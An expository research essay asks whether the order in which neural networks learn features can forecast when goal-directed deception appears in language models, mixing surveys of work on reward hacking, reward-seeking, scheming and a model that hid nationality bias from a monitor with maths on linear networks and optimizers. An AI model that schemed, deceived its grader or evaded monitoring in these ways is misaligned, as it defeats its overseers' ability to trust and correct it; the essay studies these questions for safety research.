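# Does the order in which networks learn features predict when deceptive strategies appear?

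## What is being predicted, and what a prediction would need

Neural networks learn from examples, and they pick up some patterns earlier in training than others. A body of theory holds that simple patterns tend to come first. Some AI safety researchers also expect that a capable enough model could learn to deceive the people who train it. Together, these ideas suggest that crude rules of thumb should appear before deliberate deception, and that the order of learning might indicate when deception will appear. Testing this prediction requires finding out which of several possible rules a network has learned, which is difficult. The usual example of this difficulty is a classifier that can rely on either colour or shape.

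Suppose every training image shows either a red triangle or a blue square, and the network has to sort them into two classes. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would both classify every image correctly. Finding out which rule the network has learned requires a new image, such as a blue triangle.

Networks can rely on one feature much more than another even when both predict the label equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made colour and shape equally good guides to the label, and image classifiers came to represent colour much more strongly. This bias matched what the experimenters could already read out of the network before training. In a separate test with strings of ones and zeros, the network relied on an easy pattern that agreed with the label 80% of the time rather than a hard one that agreed 90% of the time. In *Which Shortcut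 Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three different kinds of network on images whose colour, shape and other properties always varied together, then tested them on images where these properties were mismatched. When colour was treated as the correct answer, all three scored close to 100%, and the bias towards colour held over ten random starting points. When the experimenters removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size.

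In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra applies this to AI motives, noting that once training has found a redness rule that labels every image correctly, there is little pressure to find the shape rule. Evan Hubinger extends the comparison in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, arguing that a model that shares its trainers' aims and a model that only pretends to would behave alike throughout training, as the two image rules do, so the biases of the training process determine which one emerges. The comparison is a good one except that an experimenter can always tell the image rules apart with a blue triangle, while a deceptive model might recognise the equivalent test and behave well on it.

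### The stages of training

A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training gives the network an example and computes a loss, a number that is larger when the output is worse. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times. It adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, regardless of how the network arrives at its output.

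A feature is a property of the input or situation, such as redness, that a network represents and can use to choose its output. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to look for the point when a feature or behaviour appeared.

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this objective as maximising the sum of log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given those before it. Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same objective on selected pairs of instructions and good responses, which teaches the model to answer instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts,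 a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks whether the answer is right.

This last stage matters most for deception because it is the first to reward a model for satisfying a grader. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, says that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. If that is right, a deceptive strategy has to appear in the model's attempts, however rarely, before this stage can strengthen it. A step of pretraining and a step of reinforcement learning are also different units, so anyone forecasting when deception begins has to specify which one they are counting.

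### From proxy heuristics to scheming

"Deception" can mean different kinds of behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals. When an opossum plays dead, it fools a predator, but the threat triggers the act and the opossum needs no idea of what the predator thinks. Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception. They call a poker player's bluff tactical, because the player bluffs for the sake of what an opponent will then believe. Conditioned deception can be innate or learned. Their example of the learned kind is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes to play in the garden. An onlooker might take this for tactical deception, so they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining anyway, habit is the more likely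 explanation.

The same test, changing a belief and watching the behaviour, helps to sort what language models do. ("Belief" here need only mean information that a model carries and that affects its output.) Five kinds of behaviour can be roughly ranked by how much a model has to represent to produce them. Whether they also appear in that order during training is disputed.

The proxy heuristic is at the bottom. It is a rule that represents no goal but scores well in training because it correlates with the intended behaviour. The colour rule is one example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions another, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

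The next case is conditioned falsehood. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Asking the same questions without the cue distinguishes this from a proxy heuristic. The Alice model answers everyone else correctly, whereas the pneumonia classifier has no sound diagnosis to give. Still, the Alice model probably doesn't aim to make Alice believe anything, much as an opossum plays dead by reflex.

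Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing the task in the intended way. For example, a boat-racing agent kept circling to hit targets for points and never finished the race. The Alice model was not reward hacking, because its trainers wanted it to give Alice wrong answers. One way to detect reward hacking is to set a task with no honest solution. Højmark and colleagues add one impossible check to programming problems, so any program that passes every check must have cheated.

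Unlike the boat agent, a reward-seeking model represents the grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader's preferences, such as which style of code it favours. They instil the belief through training because a capable model might suspect a test if it read the claims in a prompt. They then give both copies the same task. If each copy behaves as its documents say the grader prefers, the belief is causing the behaviour. By this measure, reward-seeking rose during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, when OpenAI also saw more explicit reasoning about grading and oversight. Reward-seeking is not deception in itself, since a model that seeks the approval of an accurate grader will tell it the truth. It becomes deception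 when the model can get more reward by misleading the grader.

The top rung is scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to later power or goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reproduces a toy case in which trainers want a robot to go to place A and the robot wants to go to place B. It goes to A for as long as training could still alter its goal, then heads for B. To do this, a model needs several abilities, including situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model and how people train, test and use it. The belief test does not separate scheming from plain reward-seeking, because both follow the grader while the grader is in charge. Carlsmith proposes an "honest test", which puts the model in an episode where bad behaviour really will earn reward and gives it good evidence of this. A model that wants reward for its own sake should then behave badly, while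 a schemer may hold back because it expects to gain more by staying hidden.

If a model takes the offer, we learn something about it, but a model that declines could be either a schemer or honest, so the test is weakest at the rung that matters most. Real cases can also be hard to place on the lower rungs. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning on biased data, with a monitor that penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise loan applications in harsher words when the applicant had a disfavoured nationality. This might be planned concealment or a reflex. They would guess a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think the question needs further investigation.

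### The forecast as an argument

The prediction is about when goal-directed deception first appears, meaning behaviour that misleads the trainers and that the model chooses because it represents an outcome and expects the deception to bring it about. Predicting this from the order in which networks learn features requires four premises.

1. Networks acquire structure in an order that some measurable kind of simplicity fixes.
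2. That order carries over to large language models, through every stage of their training.
3. Proxy heuristics are simpler than deceptive strategies, in that same sense of "simple".
4. The order of acquisition governs when a behaviour appears and what persists to the end of training.

The word "measurable" is essential to premise 1, because if "simple" just means "whatever the network learned first", the premise cannot fail and predicts nothing. There is more than one candidate measure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe one line of research in which networks learn averages before correlations and correlations before subtler statistics, and another in which they fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity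 Bias*, use description length. On their account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature when the better fit to the data outweighs the longer description. This change comes as the amount of training data grows, which is not the same as time within one run. If a measure were fixed in advance and networks regularly learned the complex feature before the simple one, the premise would be refuted for that measure.

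Premise 2 would fail if one stage of training disrupted the order that another had established. Reinforcement learning is the obvious stage to check, because the model learns from its own attempts, so how often it already tries a behavior may matter more than how simple the behavior is.

Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that deception appears late. In Cotra's story about a model that designs drugs, the model first acquires a drive to understand chemistry and physics, since that nearly always helps. Later it learns that it is a model in training, and only then does it begin to disguise its motive. Deception comes late in this story because it depends on knowledge the model did not have earlier. This doesn't show that the deceptive strategy is more complex than the proxy, so late deception would not by itself confirm the premise. The training record is little help either,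 because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, a model that wants reward, a schemer and a bundle of well-fitted proxies can all have reason to behave the same way in training. A measure that passes under premise 1 would count against premise 3 if it ranked the deceptive strategy as being as simple as the proxy, or simpler.

Premise 4 contains two claims, one about timing and one about persistence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives a reason to doubt the claim about timing. It notes that a capability can appear suddenly even though the mechanisms beneath it have been developing gradually, so a model might have most of the parts of a deceptive strategy long before it shows one. The claim about persistence depends on path dependence, which is how much the final model is affected by what it learned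 earlier in the same run. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, in which case different routes lead to much the same model and we could infer little about the final model from the order in which it learned features early on.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when networks mastered the hard feature before the easy one was introduced, the easy feature still dominated their internal representations, though by a smaller margin. Learning order therefore explains only part of the easy feature's advantage. *Representation biases* (2025) attributes part of the remaining gap to the different patterns that linear and nonlinear features leave in a network. These results concern representations rather than motives, so they may not apply to scheming. Direct evidence against premise 4 would be models that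 learned features in different orders but deceived at the same rate.

### Which first, how long after, and at what step

Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but seldom make predictions about them beforehand. The main exception is the loss, which developers can forecast fairly well from a model's size and computing budget. Nobody has comparable laws for safety-relevant behaviour. A less precise forecast of deception could still be useful, depending on how much it predicts.

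The most modest claim is that models learn proxy heuristics before goal-directed deception. Small models do show this kind of ordering. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), networks that learned to solve algebra puzzles passed through the same sequence of plateaus and drops in loss across random starts and configurations. The claim about deception would be false if checkpoints showed models deceiving strategically on some kind of task before they had learned the proxy heuristics for it. But it is of limited use as a warning, because it is compatible with deception appearing a hundred steps after the heuristics, much later, or never.

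A stronger claim gives the length of the gap. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured such a gap for induction, a harmless ability that lets a model continue a sequence it saw earlier in the text. Induction relies on a simpler component that keeps track of the preceding token. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and the component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability did. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the number of examples per step, made it 2.35 times as long. The timing was more consistent when expressed as a proportion, with the component appearing at a median of 84% of the time to induction across 80 runs. A claim about the gap before deception would likewise have to name its unit in advance, and it would fail if the gap varied between runs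 by more than the forecast allowed.

The strongest claim names a training step or a range of steps. Howe fixed a rule in advance that placed induction between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, then tested it on new runs. The rule was right in all ten runs for a wider model and in nine of ten for a different artificial language. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a median error of 12.8% from a single reading taken 0.36% of the way through training. Such a forecast fails if events fall outside the stated range too often, or if the alarm sounds and nothing follows. Howe deliberately produced the second failure with a language in which tracking the preceding token was useful in itself. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop, and only a rule that combined it with a second signal avoided the error. Lead time also matters. A rule based on the loss ranked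 the original 30 runs just as accurately, but its warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

To do the same for deception, researchers would need a known precursor, and training runs in which deception never develops, to count false alarms. They would also need to recognise deception when it appeared. Induction has a numerical threshold that anyone can check, but for strategic deception, Smith and colleagues argue, researchers still lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

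## Why matrix factorization learns the strongest structure first

For one small family of networks, researchers can prove a version of premise 1, that some measurable kind of simplicity fixes the order of learning, and calculate when each piece of structure will appear. These networks only multiply matrices, so training one is matrix factorization, the task of finding two or more matrices whose product matches a target. They are far too limited to deceive anyone, but their order of learning should be the easiest to predict, and the mathematics shows what it depends on.

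### A network made of two matrices

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input *x*, a list of numbers, by a matrix *W*₁ and then by a second matrix *W*₂, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function between the layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that function, the two matrices can represent only what a single matrix could. Training them is still complicated, because the right change to each matrix depends on the current values in the other. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how the matrices change during training.

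What such a network learns depends on a table of the correlations between each input number and each output number. The singular value decomposition splits this table into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value, *s*, measures the strength of the link.

Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, a rose and an oak. Each item has its own input, which is 1 when that item is present and 0 otherwise. Each output stands for a property, and its target is normally +½ if the item has the property and −½ if it doesn't. Nine properties, such as being able to move, belong to both animals and neither plant. Two more separate the canary from the salmon, with a target of 0 for the plants. One last property weakly separates the rose from the oak, with targets of +0.07 and −0.07. The table of targets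 then has three modes. Animals against plants has strength 3, canary against salmon has strength 1, and rose against oak has strength of about 0.1. Each strength is the length of the mode's pattern across the four items, multiplied by the square root of the number of properties that share it, so the first is 1 × √9 = 3.

To get an equation for a single mode, Saxe and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated with each other and equally large, as the four items are. The weights start out small and already lined up with the modes, so that no mode interferes with another. Each mode then needs only two numbers, *p* for its size in the first matrix and *q* for its size in the second, and the network has fully learned the mode when *pq* = *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the two numbers at these rates:

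d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*)  and  d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

Time is in units of the learning time constant, which is one divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 steps.

Let *a* be the product *pq*, the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far. The product rule gives d*a*/d*t* = (*p*² + *q*²)(*s* − *a*). If *p* and *q* start equal they stay equal, so *p*² + *q*² is just 2*a*, and the equation becomes:

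d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

This equation explains why learning is slow, then fast, then slow again. At the start *a* is tiny, and because it multiplies the other factors, growth is slow. In this phase *a* is close to *a*₀e²ˢᵗ, where *a*₀ is its starting value, so it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the strength *s*. Growth is fastest when the mode is half learned. After that, growth slows as (*s* − *a*) shrinks towards zero, and *a* levels off at *s*.

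The factor *a* appears because the network has two matrices. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) also gives the solution for a single matrix. With whitened inputs, its modes follow d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and from a start near zero each mode is half learned at *t* = ln 2, about 0.69, whatever its strength. So a single matrix trained on the four items would learn all three distinctions on the same schedule, and the strong modes are learned first only when two matrices have to grow together.

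### How long each mode takes

Integrating the mode equation gives the time that a mode needs to grow from *a*₀ to any later size *a*:

*t* = (1/2*s*) · ln[ *a*(*s* − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(*s* − *a*)) ]

Setting *a* to *s*/2 gives the time at which the mode is half learned:

*t*½ = (1/2*s*) · ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

With a starting value of 0.001, the three modes of the example reach these fractions of their final size at the following times.

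| Mode | Strength | One tenth | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against plants | 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| Rose against oak | 0.1 | 12 | 23 | 34 |

The network has nearly finished learning to separate animals from plants before it is a tenth of the way to separating the canary from the salmon. The loss hardly changes between these two stages, but the weaker modes are still growing. At *t* = 1.33, the mode that separates the canary from the salmon has grown from 0.001 to 0.014, a fourteenfold increase that would barely show in the network's answers.

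The half-way time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. The starting value appears only inside a logarithm, so changing it has less effect. Starting at 0.000001 instead of 0.001 moves the three half-way times to about 2.5, 6.9 and 58. The rise from one tenth to nine tenths takes exactly as long as before, so smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without making the drops more gradual. The formula assumes that all modes start at the same size. A weak mode that starts large enough can be learned before a strong one, so a pretrained network may learn things in a different order.

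Saxe and colleagues tested the formula where its assumptions fail, on networks that started from small random weights with no special alignment. The training set had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. The predicted curves matched reasonably well, both for these networks and for one with a nonlinear function, tanh, between its layers. Saxe and colleagues thought the match for the tanh network probably depended on the task. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights behaves almost linearly, and they did not expect the formula to stay accurate once the weights had grown.

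### Why the rank grows in steps

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent modes it contains. In the example, the product *W*₂*W*₁ starts at roughly rank zero, and its rank rises to one, two and then three as the network learns each distinction.

The plateaus occur near saddle points, which are weight settings where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Setting every weight to zero gives one such point, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor. Small starting weights put the network close to this point. The network moves away slowly along the strongest mode, speeds up, and slows down again near the best rank-one fit. If rank one isn't enough to fit the data, this is another saddle point, and the process repeats with the next mode. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

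In some problems, the order of learning also determines which solution training reaches. The usual example is matrix sensing, where the data are a limited number of measurements of a hidden matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries. Usually many matrices fit all the measurements. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, credit Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) and Arora and colleagues (2019) with observing that linear networks with small starting weights tend towards low-rank solutions. Other researchers have since proved guarantees of this kind for matrix factorization and for matrix sensing with two-layer networks.

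Matrix factorization may learn the strongest structure first because its rank grows one step at a time. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) traces the observation of step-by-step learning through work by Saxe and by Gidel and colleagues (2019), then through work by Arora, Li and others on fully connected linear networks. Li and colleagues (2020) described the process as a greedy algorithm that searches for the best fit at the current rank and raises the rank only if the data still don't fit. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, so the network never learns structure that would have required a higher rank. In this setting at least, what the network learns early also persists, as premise 4 requires.

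The steps are distinct only if the modes differ enough in strength. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove how far the weaker modes lag behind in the first stage. Suppose the weights start at a typical size ε. By the time the weights for the strongest mode have grown to about 1, those for the next mode have reached roughly ε^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two strengths. If ε is 0.001 and the strengths are 3 and 1, this is 0.01, and a clear plateau follows. If the strengths are 10 and 9, it is about 0.5, and the network learns the two modes at almost the same time.

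Adding more matrices helps to separate them. For a product of *N* matrices, Saxe and colleagues derive

d*a*/d*t* = *N* · *a*^(2 − 2/*N*) · (*s* − *a*)

which is the earlier equation when *N* is 2. With three matrices, each weight *w* belonging to a mode grows at first at the rate *sw*². This is a more explosive kind of growth than an exponential, and it favours whichever mode is ahead. When the strongest mode takes off, the weights of the next one have grown only from *w*₀ to about *w*₀/(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). With the same start of 0.001 and the same strengths of 10 and 9, this comes to 0.01 instead of 0.5. A network with three matrices would therefore show two stages where a network with two would show one. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, credit Arora and colleagues and Gissin and colleagues (2020) with showing that depth strengthens step-by-step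 learning in linear networks.

### Networks that are not linear

Rank is a natural measure of a matrix's complexity, but most networks don't compute a matrix. Zhang and colleagues propose a broader measure, the number of units an architecture needs to express a function. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter slid across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different tokens in a language model). For a linear network, the number of units equals the rank. For a network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, simpler functions have fewer kinks.

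Two of their theorems apply to networks of any depth. The first is that whenever a narrow network has a point of zero gradient, every wider network of the same design also has one where it computes the same function. The second is that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. For example, two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single neuron. Together, the theorems establish that the space of possible weights contains a staircase leading from solutions that need one unit to those that need two, and so on.

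Whether training climbs the staircase is a separate question, which Zhang and colleagues answer only for certain two-layer networks and partly by what they call heuristic arguments. They find two mechanisms. In linear networks, the stages come from differences in strength between the modes of the data. If all the strengths are equal, the network jumps straight from rank zero to full rank.

In a simplified form of attention, the stages come from the random starting weights. Growth there resembles the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², which turns a small lead into a very large one. If one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first goes to infinity at *t* = 500, when the second has only reached 0.002. So the heads grow one after another even when nothing in the data causes it. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal in simulations, the plateaus became shorter but didn't vanish.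 Adding more heads also shortened them, since the largest starting values were then closer together, whereas widening the linear network had little effect. A forecaster could therefore be wrong to assume that each plateau in a network with attention corresponds to a distinct level of strength in the data.

Other networks shouldn't show the staircase at all. Large random starting weights put a network far from any of the narrow solutions. The plateaus fade as the starting weights increase, although Zhang and colleagues still saw roughly increasing complexity with intermediate starting weights. Networks with tanh neurons start off like linear ones, but nothing then keeps them near the narrow solutions, so they probably don't go from saddle to saddle in general.

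Because networks can learn in stages like these, an abrupt switch between two checkpoints is weak evidence that a model has begun to plan. In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) note that people and animals often seem to move through a series of distinct strategies as they learn a task, perhaps because they are testing hypotheses. Networks trained by gradient descent go through the same kind of series without any explicit notion of a strategy, and each apparent strategy corresponds to a saddle point.

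### How far the proofs reach in deep networks

For deep nonlinear networks, the firmest results concern the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese prove how long it lasts in networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, and a single output. They assume that the first *r* layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. The time to escape the plateau then depends on Γ, the length of the vector of correlations between the output and each input. This time is proportional to 1/Γ with one small layer, ln(1/ε)/Γ with two, and 1/(Γε^(*r* − 2)) with three or more. The total number of layers changes only the constant of proportionality.

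This resembles the mode equation, with Γ in place of *s*. A developer can compute Γ from the training data in advance. Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. After they set the unknown constant from one condition, the formula closely predicted the others, including those with the photographs. The predictions also held with the noisy, small-batch gradient descent that practitioners use.

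However, when Rawal and DeWeese gave a network a target made up of several nonlinear features, it learned the linear parts of all of them together during the first escape, in fixed proportions, rather than one by one. With a single output, the table of correlations has only one row and therefore only one mode. The escape depends on the vector sum of the features' contributions, so features that pull in opposite directions cancel out and delay it. In one set of tests, predictions from Γ had a typical error of about 0.8%, compared with 38% for predictions from the strongest single feature. The theory covers training only until the network leaves the first plateau, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether the network then learns the nonlinear parts of the features in stages.

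ReLU networks need a different treatment because their activation function has a kink where the small-weight analysis takes place. Bantzis and colleagues study the fastest direction in which a deep ReLU network can leave the saddle at zero, and prove that the deeper layers are close to rank one along it. In layer ℓ, the first singular value is larger than the second by a factor of at least ℓ^¼, up to a constant. This bound grows slowly and gives little information about the early layers.

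The early layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points evenly around a circle, give neighbouring points opposite labels, and train a three-layer ReLU network. The fastest escape route using only rank-one matrices has a speed of about 0.41, but a route with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster route. So even the first step need not have the lowest possible rank in every layer. Bantzis and colleagues suggest using bottleneck rank for these networks instead, which is the smallest number of dimensions that a function's information can pass through at some point in the middle.

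They conjecture that bottleneck rank rises step by step throughout training. Their evidence comes from a six-layer network they trained on handwritten digits, in which one large singular value stood out in every layer after the first escape and a second appeared towards the end. Kumar and Haupt get somewhat further. For a class of networks that includes ReLU networks, they prove what happens near later saddle points at which some neurons are still switched off. Training stays nearby for a long time, and the small weights of those neurons settle into a direction before they grow. They have observed, but not proved, that training then moves to another saddle point of the same kind.

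Saxe and colleagues' formula covers a whole training run for linear networks with aligned starting weights. Formal results also exist for some other linear and two-layer networks, but none of these theorems covers language model training. For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem.

### Strong correlations are not always simple ideas

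Where the theory does apply, it meets the requirement that the relevant quantity be measurable before training starts. The singular values predict which mode comes first, the length of the gap, and the step at which each mode appears. But they measure how strongly inputs and outputs correlate in a particular dataset, which is only sometimes what a person would call simplicity. Researchers have proposed other measures that can give a different order.

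In the example, the network learns the broad distinction between animals and plants before the narrow one between a canary and a salmon only because nine properties depend on the broad distinction and two on the narrow one. If 50 properties separated the canary from the salmon, that mode would have strength 5 and the network would learn it first, even though the distinction itself would be no simpler.

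The units of measurement also matter. In the version of the mode equation that Rubruck and colleagues give for some inputs that aren't whitened, the speed still depends on *s*. Doubling the size of an input doubles its correlation with the output, so the network learns from it about twice as fast, though the input carries the same information. The strongest mode may even be unrelated to the input. Rubruck and colleagues prove, for data with a certain symmetry, that linear networks with bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its result) start by learning the average output, so they give every input the same answer and only later tell the inputs apart. In the researchers' experiments, image classifiers did much the same, as did human volunteers learning a similar task.

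Some rules are short but give the network no correlation to follow. For example, suppose each input is +1 or −1 at random and the output is the product of three of them. No single input is correlated with the output, so the rule's strength in the mode equation is zero and a linear network never learns it. Rawal and DeWeese's formula doesn't apply either, because Γ is zero. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses this problem for nonlinear networks that learn from imprecise gradients. Once the network knows which three inputs matter, it can express the rule with a handful of neurons, however many other inputs there are. To discover those three inputs, it needs a much more varied set of neurons. At a fixed level of precision, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the variety required. The paper also cites earlier work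 by Barak and colleagues, in which gradient descent gradually strengthened the relevant inputs while measured performance stayed flat for a long time.

This matters for deception because a deceptive strategy might be easy to describe ("find out what the grader wants and provide it") but lack a strong correlation that training would pick up early. Conversely, if cues about the grader were strongly correlated with the right output across much of the training data, the theory predicts that a network would learn to use them early, however sophisticated the resulting behaviour looked.

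A more basic difficulty is that the equation gives no order for two rules that always agree. In the earlier example of red triangles and blue squares, colour and shape can be coded as two inputs that are both +1 for a red triangle and both −1 for a blue square. The table of correlations then contains one mode, and both inputs belong to it, so a linear network learns colour and shape at the same moment and gives them equal weight. If colour is three times as large in the input, the network still learns both at once, but colour contributes 90% of the output and shape 10%, so the network would classify a blue triangle by its colour. Nonlinear networks may favour one of two matching features for reasons that this equation leaves out.

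If a proxy heuristic and a deceptive strategy agree on all the training data, a forecaster has no separate strength for deception to put into the mode equation. The equation could predict when a network would switch from the heuristic to deception only if the training data included cases where the two behave differently and someone could measure the strength of that difference.

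## What counts as simple, and when the order changes

Researchers use several measures of simplicity besides the singular value. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, expects these measures to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. But they may not agree on how simple a deceptive strategy is. Even when one measure predicts the learning order well in one set-up, changing the optimizer, architecture, dataset or starting weights can change that order.

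### Five measures

| Measure | A feature is simple if | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | it correlates strongly with the output | the training data |
| Frequency | small changes to the input rarely change its value | a definition of the feature |
| Order of statistics | averages or pairwise correlations reveal it | the training data |
| Description length | a short set of instructions specifies it | a language for the instructions |
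| Decoding depth | a linear readout can recover it from early layers | a trained network |

Frequency means the same here as it does in sound. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and a low-frequency function consists mostly of slow ones. The overall brightness of a photograph is a low-frequency feature, because changing one pixel hardly affects it. The earlier rule that multiplies three inputs of +1 or −1 is high-frequency, because flipping any one input flips the answer.

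That rule is also complex if we measure complexity by statistical order, because it shows up only in statistics that combine all three inputs with the label. But it has a short description.

Ideally, a feature's description length is the length of the shortest program that computes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers measure lengths using a particular code, and the ranking of features by simplicity can depend on which code they choose.

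Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured decoding depth in a ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers and shortcut connections that let information skip some of them. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the output. Then, at different depths in the network, they fitted a linear probe, a simple model that tries to read a feature from a layer's activations. A feature's complexity is

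*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) · (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of layers and *I*ₗ is the amount of information about the feature that the probe can extract at layer ℓ. Detectors for grass and sky had low scores, while detectors for ears and structured objects had high ones. The simple features dominated early in training and the complex ones emerged gradually, as premise 1 would suggest.

This measure is hard to use for forecasting because it requires a trained network. The scores also change during training. Fel and colleagues found that the features that most influenced the classifier's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on. A feature can therefore have a low score partly because long training has made it readable at an earlier layer.

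*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes an experiment with a pair of features that two measures rank differently. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one extra bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit. Every image of a 3, for instance, had its pixel in the same place. The pixel has a much shorter description than the digit, because a list of ten positions is enough to identify the digit, whereas a rule for reading handwriting is long. The digit probably has the greater strength, because it affects many pixels.

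The network relied almost entirely on the digit for much of its early training, so strength predicts the order correctly here, while description length does not. Making the extra pixel brighter increases its correlation with the label without changing the length of the rule. When the experimenters did this, the network's accuracy on plain digits fell, as expected if strength determines the order. However, they inferred the two strengths from the network's behaviour rather than calculating them from the data beforehand, so the experiment didn't test a prediction made in advance.

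### Changing the optimizer

The network in that experiment learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. SGD is one kind of optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights. Developers of large models generally use other optimizers. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable. Adam, for many years the default, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. DeepSeek used Muon, a newer optimizer, to train DeepSeek-V4.

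Muon takes the gradient for a whole weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, and splits it into modes. It then sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, at least approximately, so that a mode with a weak gradient gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient. In a linear network with two matrices, this removes the reason that strong modes come first. Under a simplified version of Muon, both of a mode's weights grow at a rate of 1, whatever its strength *s*. Starting from almost zero, the amount learned is

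*a* = *t*², until *a* reaches *s*

so the network finishes learning a mode at *t* = √*s*. For the earlier example with strengths of 3, 1 and 0.1, the finishing times are about 1.73, 1 and 0.32. The weak distinction between a rose and an oak, which gradient descent learned last by a wide margin, is now complete first. (These times show only the order, as a unit of time means something different for each optimizer.) There are no plateaus, and at no point has the network learned the strongest mode alone.

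The digit experiment gave a similar result in a nonlinear network. To find out which feature the network relied on, Dragutinović and colleagues tested it on images in which the digit and the pixel indicated different answers. After training with SGD, the network mostly followed the digit, even when trained for ten times as long. When trained on the same images with Muon, it started using the pixel earlier and ended up following it more than the digit.

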